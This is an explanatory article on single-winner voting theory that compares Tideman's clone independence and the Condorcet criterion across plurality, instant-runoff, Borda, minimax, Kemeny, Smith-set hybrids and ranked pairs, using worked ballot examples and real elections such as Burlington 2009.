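# Clone independence and the Condorcet criterion in single-winner voting

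## What do the clone and Condorcet criteria require?

Different single-winner voting rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, compares them by criteria, which are properties that a rule satisfies only if they hold for every possible set of ballots. The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect any candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet seems to have been the first to propose it, in 1785. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced clone independence in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) to rule out elections whose outcome depends on whether somebody very similar to a candidate is also on the ballot.

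Many voting rules meet the Condorcet criterion, and a few are independent of clones. Rules that do both without some other serious defect are rare, and understanding why requires precise definitions.

### Ballots and margins

Both criteria apply to elections with ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. The list of all voters' rankings is the profile. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several tied winners. The profile also determines how each pair of candidates would fare head to head. To find candidate x's margin over y, count the voters who prefer x to y and subtract those who prefer y to x.

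Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, work through a profile with twelve voters and four candidates. One voter ranks the candidates abcd (a first, d last), seven rank them abdc and four rank them bacd. Each cell below gives the row candidate's margin over the column candidate.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| **b** | −4 | – | 12 | 12 |
| **c** | −12 | −12 | – | −2 |
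| **d** | −12 | −12 | 2 | – |

Eight voters put a above b and four put b above a, so the top row shows a margin of 4. The margin of b over a is −4, so the lower half of the table repeats the upper half with the signs reversed. A margin table contains less information than the ballots, and in general it does not determine how many voters ranked each candidate first. Some voting rules need those first-place counts, but many others, including ranked pairs, need only the margins.

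### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

In the table, a has a positive margin over every other candidate, so a is the Condorcet winner (Tideman's term is "dominant candidate"). A profile cannot have two Condorcet winners, since each would have to beat the other, but it can have none. Suppose three voters submit the rankings abc, bca and cab. The voters with abc and cab prefer a to b, so a beats b by two to one. By the same count, b beats c and c beats a. In this majority cycle, whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate to the winner. The Condorcet criterion does not constrain the choice here, because there is no Condorcet winner.

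Even when there is a cycle, some candidates may have no claim to win. If a fourth candidate, d, joins the election and all three voters rank d last, the cycle among a, b and c remains, but d loses to each of them. The Smith set excludes d because it is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group, here a, b and c. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate.

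The Schwartz set differs from the Smith set only in its handling of tied pairs. A group of candidates is unbeaten if no outsider beats any of its members. The Schwartz set consists of every candidate who belongs to an unbeaten group with no smaller unbeaten group inside it. If one voter ranks the candidates abc and another ranks them cab, both prefer a to b, while c ties with a and with b. The Smith set contains all three candidates because nobody beats c. The Schwartz set contains only a and c, each of whom is unbeaten alone. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) note in *Split Cycle* that the political theorist Thomas Schwartz called the Smith set GETCHA ("generalized top-choice assumption") and the Schwartz set GOCHA ("generalized optimal choice axiom"). Tideman's paper treats GOCHA as a voting rule that elects everybody in the Schwartz set.

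### Who counts as a clone

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, whom every voter ranks together, with no outsider between them or tied with them. The twelve-voter profile contains two such sets, since every voter ranks a and b together at the top and c and d together at the bottom. Voters may prefer one clone to another and may disagree about their order. Here, eight prefer a to b and four prefer b to a. In every profile, clones have the same margin against each candidate outside the set, so rows a and b of the table are identical in the columns for c and d. Candidates with equal margins against all others are not always clones, so identifying clones requires the ballots. For example, if one voter submits xzy and another yzx, then x and y both have a margin of zero against z, but z is between them on both ballots.

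Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, explain the word "clones" with a spatial model of elections. Voters locate candidates in a shared space of attributes, which might be as simple as a line from left to right, and prefer candidates closer to their own position. No voter will rank anyone between two candidates at the same point, but some possible voter would if the two were at different points, however close together. For example, if three candidates are on a line at 0, 1 and 10, a voter at 5.2 is 4.2 away from the candidate at 1, 4.8 from the one at 10, and 5.2 from the one at 0, and therefore ranks the candidate at 10 between the two neighbours.

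The inference from ballots back to the space is weaker. A group of candidates may stay together on every ballot only because no voter in this electorate is positioned to separate them. Zavist and Tideman therefore claim only that an unbroken group is consistent with its members being arbitrarily close to one another, which is enough to justify calling them clones. Because clones must stay together on every ballot, one eccentric voter can break up a clone set. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) accordingly considers perfect clones unlikely in any large political election.

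### How clones distort an election

At the age of twelve, Tideman was up for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11 under plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most votes. If Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's voters all ranked Michelle second, the two girls were clones, and Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot. If Tideman's supporters also ranked Michelle second, she was the Condorcet winner, since she would also have beaten Charlotte 25 to 11. Plurality therefore fails both criteria on this one set of ballots.

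The same arithmetic applies to Florida in the 2000 presidential election, where George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit imagine ranked ballots on which every Gore voter ranked Nader second and every Nader voter ranked Gore second. If Nader is removed, Gore wins by 3,009,741 to 2,912,790. They add that some real voters would surely have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, so the two were not strictly clones.

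In both cases the extra candidate hurts a similar one by splitting the vote. Under other rules an extra candidate helps. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on each ballot, and elects the highest total. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, offers an example with five voters, of whom two rank x over y and three rank y over x. With only these two on the ballot, y wins by 3 points to 2. Then a copy, x', enters, and every voter ranks it just below x:

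| Voters | Ranking | Points for x | Points for y | Points for x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x, x', y | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | y, x, x' | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **6** | **2** |

Now x wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The copy gives x an extra point on all five ballots, but gives y one only on the three ballots that rank y above x. More copies widen the gap. Even if only one voter in ten prefers x to y, x wins with nine copies, by 91 points to 90 if there are ten voters. A faction under Borda therefore has a reason to nominate as many inferior copies of its favourite as it can, whereas under plurality it has a reason to nominate copies of its opponent, as Tideman did.

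### The two conditions of clone independence

Clone independence rules out both distortions. Removing one member of a clone set must not change whether some member of that set wins or whether any given outsider wins. Because the conditions hold in both directions, they also cover adding a clone.

Zavist and Tideman gave them a rigorous form. Write *A* for the set of candidates on the ballot, *s* for the profile, *C(s)* for a clone set in that profile and *V(A, s)* for the set of winners that the rule returns. A backslash marks removal, so *A\x* and *s\x* are the candidates and the profile after x has gone. "Clone choice" is independent if, for every clone set *C(s)* and every x in it,

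*C(s) ∩ V(A, s) ≠ ∅* if and only if *(C(s)\x) ∩ V(A\x, s\x) ≠ ∅*.

The symbol ∩ picks out the candidates that two sets have in common and ∅ is the empty set, so the left-hand side means that at least one clone is among the winners. "Non-clone choice" is independent if, for every clone x and every candidate y who is not a clone of x,

*y ∈ V(A, s)* if and only if *y ∈ V(A\x, s\x)*,

where ∈ means "belongs to". A rule is independent of clones if it passes on both counts for all profiles. Plurality fails on both in the school election. When Charlotte leaves, a clone wins where none had won before, and Tideman, who is nobody's clone, stops winning.

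These conditions don't determine which clone should win. They are satisfied if Michelle wins with Charlotte on the ballot and Charlotte would win without Michelle, even if every voter prefers Michelle. Zavist and Tideman defend this. They argue that if the better of two clones deserves to win when it runs, the other should win when the better one doesn't, because the number of candidates at a location should not affect which location wins.

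A stronger criterion would require that removing any losing candidate, clone or not, never change the winner. No rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain can always meet this criterion, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, and a rule elects a. If b withdraws, c beats a by two votes to one. If the rule elects b or c instead, removing one of the losers changes the winner in the same way. Zavist and Tideman therefore present clone independence as a weaker form of this criterion that some practical rules can satisfy. The three-voter cycle is not a counterexample to clone independence because it contains no clones.

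### Fairness, support and ties

Tideman also required voting rules to meet some further conditions, because neither criterion would be worth much in a rule that was otherwise perverse. Anonymity means that all voters count alike, so the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. A committee in which the chair's ballot counts double violates it. Neutrality means that all candidates count alike, so if every voter swaps the positions of x and y, the outcomes for x and y are also swapped. A rule that keeps the incumbent in office unless two thirds of voters object is not neutral.

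Monotonicity, which Tideman calls "non-negative responsiveness", requires that a winner still win if a voter moves that candidate up and changes nothing else. Suppose a rule elects whoever has the second-most first places. In the school election, Michelle would win with 12, behind Tideman's 13. If one of Tideman's supporters then moved her to the top, she would have 13 and he would have 12, so he would win instead. This rule is artificial, but instant-runoff voting, which several countries use, can also make a candidate lose because of extra support.

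Anonymity and neutrality make some ties unavoidable. In the earlier example of abc, bca and cab, replacing a by b, b by c and c by a gives the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must therefore declare a three-way tie. Tideman required only that ties be breakable by one ballot. A rule is resolvable if, for any tied winner, adding some single ballot makes that candidate the sole winner. Plurality is resolvable. If two candidates tie with 13 votes each, for example, one more ballot for either makes that candidate the sole winner.

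The rule that elects the whole Schwartz set is not resolvable. Suppose nine voters split evenly among the three cyclic rankings, so that every margin in the cycle is 3. One more ballot of abc changes the margins to 4, 4 and 2, but the cycle remains, so the three candidates still tie. The rule would return the same tie with millions of voters and margins in the tens of thousands, even if one head-to-head result were far closer than the rest.

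That is a serious failing. Tideman argues that people vote in order to settle on a single course of action, and that they have not done so until there is one winner. A lottery or a designated tie-breaker must then make the final choice, which is why he calls the Schwartz rule "only half a voting rule". Rules that meet the Condorcet criterion all agree when there is a Condorcet winner, so they can differ only on the remaining profiles, and a rule that answers every top-level cycle with a tie contributes very little there. The ties can also be large. For random profiles with very many voters, Holliday and Pacuit estimate that the Smith set contains on average 1.17 of 3 candidates, 4.68 of 10 and 22.94 of 30. They see no justification for requiring that a single extra ballot always be enough to break a tie, but they too want a rule that narrows the field.

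Tideman examined thirteen existing rules and found none that combined clone independence with the Condorcet criterion, monotonicity and resolvability. He then devised ranked pairs, which accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. He proved that it always satisfies the Condorcet criterion, monotonicity and resolvability, and that it is independent of clones except possibly when certain margins are zero or equal.

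## Why did the rules known before 1987 fail to combine them?

The thirteen rules in Tideman's survey use different information from the ballots. Plurality uses only first places. Instant-runoff voting, which he calls the alternative vote, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next candidate on it. Coombs's rule instead removes the candidate with the most last places. Approval voting uses no rankings, and voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Borda's rule gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot. Nanson's rule removes everyone with a below-average Borda score and recounts until one candidate is left. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if not.

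The other six start from head-to-head contests. One elects the whole Schwartz set, and Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. The simplified Dodgson rule adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the lowest total. Young's rule finds, for each candidate, the largest collection of ballots on which that candidate would be the Condorcet winner, and elects the candidate whose collection is largest. Tideman lists the last rule under Condorcet's name, but it is now usually called Kemeny's, after John Kemeny, who proposed it independently in 1959. It scores every possible ranking of the candidates and elects the candidate at the top of the ranking with the best score.

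| Rule | Condorcet criterion | Monotonicity | Resolvability | Clone independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | yes | no |
| Approval voting | no | yes | yes | no |
| Instant-runoff voting | no | no | yes | yes |
| Schwartz set | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Coombs | no | no | yes | no |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | no |
| Black | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | no |
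| Copeland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Simplified Dodgson | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nanson | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes | pairs only |
| Young | yes | yes | yes | pairs only |

There are several near misses here. Five rules lack only clone independence, and the Schwartz rule lacks only resolvability.

The entries for plurality and approval voting need some interpretation, because their ballots contain no rankings. Tideman gives each voter a ranking and considers how that voter would then mark the ballot. Approval voting handles clones well when no voter distinguishes between them, since anyone who approves of one will approve of the rest. But every pupil in the school election might have approved of only one favourite, and Charlotte's nomination would then have had the same effect as under plurality.

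### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones because an eliminated clone's votes go to the remaining clones. When several clones replace a candidate a, they split a's first-place votes, and every other candidate keeps the same number of them. The first candidate eliminated must therefore be either a clone or the one eliminated first in the original election.

When an outsider is eliminated, each of its ballots passes to the same outsider as in the original election, or to a clone if it would have passed to *a*. When a clone is eliminated while others remain, all its ballots pass to other clones, because nobody ranks an outsider between them, so the outsiders' totals don't change. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer apply this reasoning to each round in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. While two or more clones remain, the outsiders are eliminated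 in their original order. The last clone then holds the same votes that *a* would have held at that point, and the rest of the count is identical.

Two candidates may tie for the fewest first places. Officials usually break such ties as they arise, but for the proof to cover them, Tideman considers every way of breaking each tie and treats any candidate who wins in at least one case as a winner. If that leaves several winners, a lottery with equal chances would reward a faction for nominating more clones. Tideman would instead draw one voter at random and elect whichever of them that voter ranks highest.

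Freeman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that repeatedly removes the lowest scorer resists clones in this way. According to *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024), the only other standard rules that do are certain Condorcet rules, such as ranked pairs. These are much more complicated, so it is harder to persuade voters and politicians to adopt them.

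However, the count can remove a Condorcet winner early. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with a Republican r, a Democrat d and a Progressive p:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | r, d, p |
| 29 | d, p, r |
| 34 | p, d, r |

The Democrat, d, beats p by 66 to 34 and r by 63 to 37, but has the fewest first-place votes, 29, and is eliminated first. Those ballots pass to p, who beats r by 63 to 37. The other 71 voters rank d second, but d is eliminated before those rankings can count.

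Instant-runoff voting elects p in this profile, although 66 of the 100 voters prefer d to p. If r had not run, d would have beaten p, so r changes the winner without winning. Clone independence allows this because r is not a clone of either candidate. The candidates d and p are clones, since all 100 voters rank them next to each other, but clone independence ensures only that one of them wins, whether or not both run.

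The real election had more candidates but followed the same pattern. According to Electowiki's *2009 Burlington mayoral election*, when three candidates remained, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive Bob Kiss had 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. Yet voters had ranked Montroll above Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476, and majorities also preferred him to every other candidate. In 2010 the city voted by 52 to 48 percent to repeal instant-runoff voting. Alaska's first instant-runoff election, for a US House seat in August 2022, was similar. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) reports that Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin by about three points in the final round, although majorities preferred Nick Begich, who had already been eliminated, to each of them.

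In simulations, clone independence gives only partial protection against losing candidates who change the result. In *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, the economist James Green-Armytage placed 99 voters and 15 candidates at random in a four-dimensional space of issues. He then checked whether losing candidates could get a winner closer to their own position by withdrawing. They could in 54.6 percent of 10,000 trials under plurality, in 29.8 percent under instant-runoff voting, and in 1.4 percent under ranked pairs. Cycles are rare in this model, and a Condorcet winner remains one after a loser withdraws.

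Instant-runoff voting also violates monotonicity, since a winning candidate can lose when some voters rank that candidate higher. In an example adapted from Green-Armytage, seven voters rank the candidates abc, eight bca, two cba and six cab. Candidate a has seven first places, and b and c have eight each, so a is eliminated and b beats c by 15 to 8. If the two cba voters move b to the top, c has the fewest first places, with six. After c is eliminated, a beats b by 13 to 10.

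### The Schwartz set

The Schwartz rule satisfies both clone independence and the Condorcet criterion. A Condorcet winner is an unbeaten group of one, and every other unbeaten group must include that candidate, so the Schwartz set contains only the Condorcet winner.

Clones make no difference because membership in the Schwartz set depends only on chains of head-to-head wins, in which one candidate beats a second, who beats a third, and so on. A candidate belongs if it has a chain back to every rival that has a chain to it. All the clones in a clone set have the same results against outsiders, so a chain that enters the clone set at one clone and leaves at another could pass through any single clone instead. Removing one of several clones therefore neither breaks nor creates a connection between outsiders. The same chains from outsiders also reach every clone. If those chains don't exclude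 them all, at least one clone belongs to the Schwartz set, however many are running.

The lack of resolvability, illustrated earlier by the nine-voter cycle, results from using only the direction of each head-to-head result. In a three-way cycle, the directions alone don't favor any candidate. Copeland's rule also fails because each of the three has one win. No neutral rule that uses only directions can be resolvable. A rule that meets all four criteria must therefore use more information, such as the sizes of the margins, but clones can affect rules that use margins.

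### Rules that add up results

A single example of Tideman's defeats seven of the thirteen rules. It has 48 voters, all of whom rank v and w together and y and z together:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

These are the margins of the row candidates over the column candidates:

| | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
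| **v** | – | 2 | 18 | −14 | −14 |
| **w** | −2 | – | 18 | −14 | −14 |
| **x** | −18 | −18 | – | 16 | 16 |
| **y** | 14 | 14 | −16 | – | 2 |
| **z** | 14 | 14 | −16 | −2 | – |

If each pair of clones were one candidate, this would be an ordinary three-way cycle. Candidates v and w each beat x by 18, x beats both y and z by 16, and y and z each beat both v and w by 14.

Adding up the margins in each candidate's row ranks the candidates in the same order as Borda points. With all five candidates, y has the highest total, 14, and x has −4. If w withdraws, one of x's two defeats by 18 disappears, so x's total rises to 14 while y's falls to 0, and x wins. Black's rule gives the same two results because neither election has a Condorcet winner. Nanson's rule also switches from y to x. Under Copeland's rule, y has three pairwise wins and x has two, but without w they tie on two each, which puts x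 among the winners.

Kemeny's rule is subtler. To score a ranking, one takes every pair of candidates and adds the margin if the ranking follows the majority, or subtracts it if not. No ranking can follow every majority in a cycle, so the best one overrules the wins that cost least in total. Here that means overruling one side of the triangle:

| Candidates running | Overruling v, w over x | Overruling x over y, z | Overruling y, z over v, w | Kemeny winner |
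|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 36 | 32 | 56 | y |
| Without w | 18 | 32 | 28 | x |
| Without w and z | 18 | 16 | 14 | v |

With all five candidates running, overruling x's two wins by 16 keeps the total overruled margin smallest, which gives the ranking yzvwx. Removing w halves the total margin of the wins over x, so those are overruled instead and x wins. Removing z as well makes y's single win over v the smallest to overrule, so v wins. Each of the three groups has now won, although no voter has changed a preference and the margins between the groups have stayed the same.

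The other two rules that fail here are simplified Dodgson and Coombs. Simplified Dodgson elects y, whose defeats add up to 16. Without z, the total for v drops from 28 to 14, and v wins. Under Coombs's rule, vote splitting helps the clones instead of hurting them. Clones y and z split the last places eight to nine, so x, with 16, is eliminated first, and y eventually wins. Without z, y has 17 last places and is eliminated first. Coombs's rule has few other merits, since in another of Tideman's examples it eliminates a candidate whom four of seven voters rank first.

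### Minimax and cycles among clones

Minimax avoids this double counting because it ranks candidates only by their worst defeat. If an outsider loses to a rival by 18, losing to the rival's clone by 18 as well doesn't make its worst defeat any larger. If there are only two clones, at least one of them does not lose to the other, so its worst defeat is the same as it would be if the other weren't running. The second clone can therefore replace the first as the winner, or tie with it, but it cannot affect whether an outsider wins.

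With three clones this argument breaks down, since each of them may lose to another. Tideman gives 27 ballots on which w, x and y are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Fifteen voters place all three clones above z, and twelve place z first, so z loses to each clone by 3. The clones have larger defeats among themselves: w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5. Minimax therefore elects z, whose worst defeat is the smallest. If w withdraws, x beats both remaining candidates and wins. Young's rule fails on the same ballots. It allows fractions of a ballot to be removed, and removing slightly more than three ballots makes z the Condorcet winner, whereas more than five must be removed for w.

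### Repairing the old rules

Since z is not in the Schwartz set, an obvious repair is to apply minimax only to candidates who are. On these ballots it works, because w wins, and if w withdraws another clone wins. Tideman then constructed an election that defeats the repaired rule too:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
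| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

Here v, w and x are clones that form their own cycle, in which v beats w by 9, w beats x by 11 and x beats v by 7. Each clone beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 1. This wider cycle puts all five candidates in the Schwartz set, so restricting minimax to that set removes nobody. Minimax elects y, whose worst defeat, by 3, is the smallest. If v withdraws, w's only remaining defeat is to z, by 1, and w wins.

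The clones are excluded because the cycle among them is deep. They lose to outsiders by only one vote but lose heavily to one another. Tideman concludes that the depth of a cycle among clones must not affect whether a clone or an outsider wins. Ranked pairs meets this requirement and elects v here. Restricting minimax to the Smith set does not help, and Green-Armytage's *Voting methods* lists that rule as not independent of clones.

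Two other repairs add a step before an existing rule. One elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting, where Black's rule uses Borda. The other first finds clone sets, holds a contest within each, and eliminates the losers before applying another rule. Tideman accepts that such steps could produce rules that satisfy both criteria.

However, adding a Condorcet test before instant-runoff voting is not enough to satisfy both criteria. Suppose three clones replace d in the simplified Burlington ballots. The 37 voters rank them d1, d2, d3, the 29 rank them d2, d3, d1, and the 34 rank them d3, d1, d2. Each clone loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the rule uses instant-runoff voting. Nobody ranks d1 or d3 first, so they are eliminated, followed by d2 with 29 first places, and p wins. If d1 had withdrawn, d2 would have been the Condorcet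 winner. Merging the clones before the Condorcet test would prevent this.

Tideman rejects all such two-stage rules because they lack "coherence". Under every rule in his survey, the result depends only on the fraction of voters who submit each possible ballot. One can therefore picture an election as a point in a space whose coordinates are these fractions, and a rule as a division of that space into regions, one for each winner. A preliminary test splits the space into two parts, with a different method used in each. Where the parts meet, the regions generally have what Tideman calls "ragged edges".

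Suppose, for example, that the school election merges clones and then uses plurality. If all the pupils rank Michelle and Charlotte together and most prefer Michelle to Charlotte, Michelle represents the pair and wins. But if one of Charlotte's supporters ranks Tideman second and Michelle third, the girls are no longer clones, so the count does not merge them and Tideman wins on the split vote. One such ballot would be enough even if every group were a million times larger.

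The objection is based on a view of what a reasonable rule should look like, and does not identify a criterion that every two-stage rule violates. Another argument against merging clones is that perfect clones are unlikely in a large electorate, so the test would almost never find any, and the old rule would still split votes between candidates who are nearly clones.

### Combining the Smith set with instant-runoff voting

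Tideman later came to favour a two-stage rule, which he described in his book *Collective Decisions and Voting* (2006). It removes everyone outside the Smith set, then removes the remaining candidate with the fewest first places, and repeats both steps until one candidate is left. The reviewer Warren D. Smith, an advocate of scoring candidates instead of ranking them (and not the Smith of the Smith set), thought Tideman especially liked this combination.

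The reason, in Smith's paraphrase, was resistance to strategic voting. Under rules based on margins, voters can sometimes defeat a leading candidate by "burying" it, or ranking it lower than they sincerely would. Burying reduces the candidate's margins over others, perhaps enough to create a cycle, but not its first-place votes, because voters who prefer someone else weren't ranking it first anyway.

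Green-Armytage compares four rules of this kind, naming them after people who defined or suggested them, or after their ingredients ("AV" stands for the alternative vote):

| Rule | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Smith-AV | Remove everyone outside the Smith set, then use instant-runoff voting |
| Tideman | Repeat the Smith-set step after each removal |
| Benham | Remove the candidate with the fewest first places until one of those left beats all the others |
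| Woodall | Elect the member of the Smith set who lasts longest in an ordinary instant-runoff count |

All four elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and a member of the Smith set otherwise. They also satisfy mutual majority, which means that if more than half the voters rank the same group of candidates above everyone else, a member of that group wins.

Green-Armytage's comparison does not cover clone independence, but the earlier proof implies that Smith-AV has this property. Any outsider who beats one clone beats them all, so the Smith set contains all the clones, none of them, or only clones. If it contains all the clones and some outsiders, they all enter the instant-runoff count, which is independent of clones. If it contains only clones, one of them must win. In the election with three versions of d, for instance, the first step removes p and r. The same reasoning applies each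 time Tideman's version recalculates the Smith set.

These rules do not contradict the result of the 1987 survey, because none of them satisfies monotonicity. In the earlier example where b loses after two voters raise b to the top, the three candidates form a cycle both before and after the change. All three are therefore in the Smith set, and all four hybrids elect the same winners as instant-runoff voting.

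Some of the four hybrids also have weaknesses that the others lack. Suppose that eight voters rank the candidates acbd, three bacd, seven cbda and five dbac. All the candidates are in the Smith set, and a wins under Smith-AV and under Tideman's version. Adding two ballots that list only a makes a lose. The new ballots reverse d's narrow win over a, which removes d from the Smith set. The five dbac ballots therefore count for b from the start, c is eliminated instead of b, and b beats a by 15 to 10.

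The rules of Woodall and Benham aren't affected in this way, but removing a candidate outside the Smith set can change who they elect. If six voters rank the candidates dabc, five bcad and four cabd, then a, b and c form a cycle and each beats d. Both rules elect b, but they elect a if d withdraws.

In return, the hybrids offer fewer opportunities for strategic voting. Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters and four candidates placed at random in a two-dimensional space. He counted the trials in which some group of voters, all casting the same altered ballot, could elect somebody they preferred to the sincere winner. Such a group existed in about 10 or 11 percent of trials under the hybrids, 12 percent under instant-runoff voting, 36 percent under ranked pairs and 49 percent under plurality. These figures are lower bounds, because a group whose members cast different ballots could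 succeed in other trials.

Tideman's evidence for the book came from 87 real elections. Smith objected that the calculation assumes a single group with identical preferences that knows every other ballot, while nobody else reacts. Tideman replied that he saw a different flaw, because most of the elections had used the single transferable vote, a relative of instant-runoff voting under which strategy is difficult. Green-Armytage avoided that bias by simulating voters, but still assumed that one group acts alone.

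The coherence objection applies to the hybrids as well. Consider 101 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | r, d, p |
| 27 | d, p, r |
| 24 | p, d, r |
| 10 | p, r, d |

Here d is the Condorcet winner, beating r by 51 to 50 and p by 67 to 34. If one voter changes from pdr to prd, r beats d by 51 to 50 and the three candidates form a cycle. All four hybrids then remove d, who has the fewest first places, and elect p, the favourite of the voter who buried d. Ranked pairs would still elect d, because it would skip d's one-vote defeat by r, which has the smallest of the three margins and would complete the cycle.

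## How does ranked pairs satisfy both criteria?

In that last election, ranked pairs breaks a single cycle at its smallest margin. With more candidates, cycles can overlap, and breaking one may or may not break another. Ranked pairs breaks them all in one pass through the head-to-head results.

### The algorithm

The count has four steps:

1. List every head-to-head win, from the largest margin to the smallest.
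2. Accept the first win on the list. Its winner must then finish above its loser in the final ranking.
3. Work down the list, accepting each win unless it would complete a cycle with wins accepted earlier. Skip it if it would.
4. Elect the candidate at the top of the final ranking.

*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) gives an example in which a beats b by 5, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Ranked pairs accepts the first two wins and skips the third, which would create a cycle, so the ranking is abc and a wins. It always accepts the two largest wins, because a cycle needs at least three.

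If no pair is tied, the accepted wins settle the order of every two candidates. If a beats b, either the count accepts this win and a finishes above b, or a chain of accepted wins already leads from b to a and b finishes above a. Brill and Fischer's *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* therefore treats skipping a win as recording the opposite order. A computer can quickly check whether a win would complete a cycle.

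Tideman describes the same count as a process of elimination. It starts with every possible ranking of the candidates and, for each win in turn, crosses out the rankings that contradict that win. If a win would cross out every remaining ranking, the count skips it. The two descriptions match because a set of wins is consistent with some ranking exactly when it contains no cycle.

### Running it on a cycle among clones

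The hardest test so far was the 27-ballot election that defeated minimax even when only members of the Schwartz set could win, where the clones v, w and x form a cycle inside a wider one. Five candidates have 120 possible rankings, and the count reduces them to one:

| Margin | Win | Decision | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | w over x | accept | 60 |
| 9 | v over w | accept | 20 |
| 7 | x over v | skip | 20 |
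| 5 | y over z | accept | 10 |
| 3 | v, w and x over y | accept | 1 |
| 1 | z over v, w and x | skip | 1 |

After the count accepts the first two wins, v must finish above w and w above x, so it must reject x's win over v. The win of y over z places y above z, and the three wins by 3 place all the clones above y. The final ranking is vwxyz, so v wins. The count can take the three wins by 3 in any order, because it can accept them all.

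If v withdraws, w beats x by 11, y beats z by 5, and w and x each beat y by 3. The count accepts all these wins and skips z's two remaining wins by 1, so w wins. Removing either of the other clones also leaves the win inside the clone set:

| Withdrawn clone | Final ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| none | v, w, x, y, z | v |
| v | w, x, y, z | w |
| w | x, v, y, z | x |
| x | v, w, y, z | v |

When w, a losing candidate, withdraws, the winner changes from v to x. Without w, no chain leads from v to x, so ranked pairs accepts x's win over v. Clone independence allows this change because x and v are clones. The outsiders y and z rank below the clones in the same order before and after w withdraws.

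With all five candidates running, v wins even though x beat v by 7. The method overrules x's win over v because v beat w by 9 and w beat x by 11, both larger margins. Zavist and Tideman show that whenever the final ranking puts one candidate above another who beat them, a chain of wins leads down the ranking from the first to the second, and every win in the chain is at least as large as the one it overrules. They call a ranking with this property a "stack", and prove that the stacks are exactly the rankings that the algorithm can produce.

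The algorithm can produce more than one ranking if wins of equal size conflict. Tideman's version then considers the equal wins in every possible order, and each candidate who ranks first under at least one order is a tied winner. If the algorithm reaches pairs with a margin of zero while several rankings are still possible, all of those rankings count. As with instant-runoff voting, Tideman would break the tie by drawing a random voter's ballot.

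### Comparing whole rankings

The algorithm is easy to run but hard to prove things about, because changing one margin can affect every later decision. For his proofs, Tideman used a second definition that compares complete rankings by the majorities they overrule. He describes it as minimax applied to rankings instead of candidates.

The simplest version would choose the rankings whose largest overruled margin is as small as possible. *Prudent ranking rules* (Lamboray, 2007) studies these rankings, which Arrow and Raynaud introduced as "prudent orders". In the election above, the 20 rankings with v above w and w above x overrule x's win by 7 and nothing larger. Some of them have y or z at the top, so v, y and z would tie. If the clone v withdrew, only the ranking wxyz would overrule no margin larger than 1, so w would win alone and the outsiders y and z would lose.

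Rankings that overrule the same large majority must therefore be compared on the majorities where they differ. Take two rankings, R and S, and consider only the pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. Let K be the largest margin among these pairs. R dominates S if K is greater than zero and R follows the majority on every one of these pairs with a margin of K. A candidate wins if they are at the top of a ranking that no other ranking dominates.

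For example, vwxyz and zvwxy both rank v above x even though x beats v, so x's win does not affect the comparison. The largest margin on which they differ is y's win over z by 5. Only vwxyz ranks y above z, so it dominates zvwxy.

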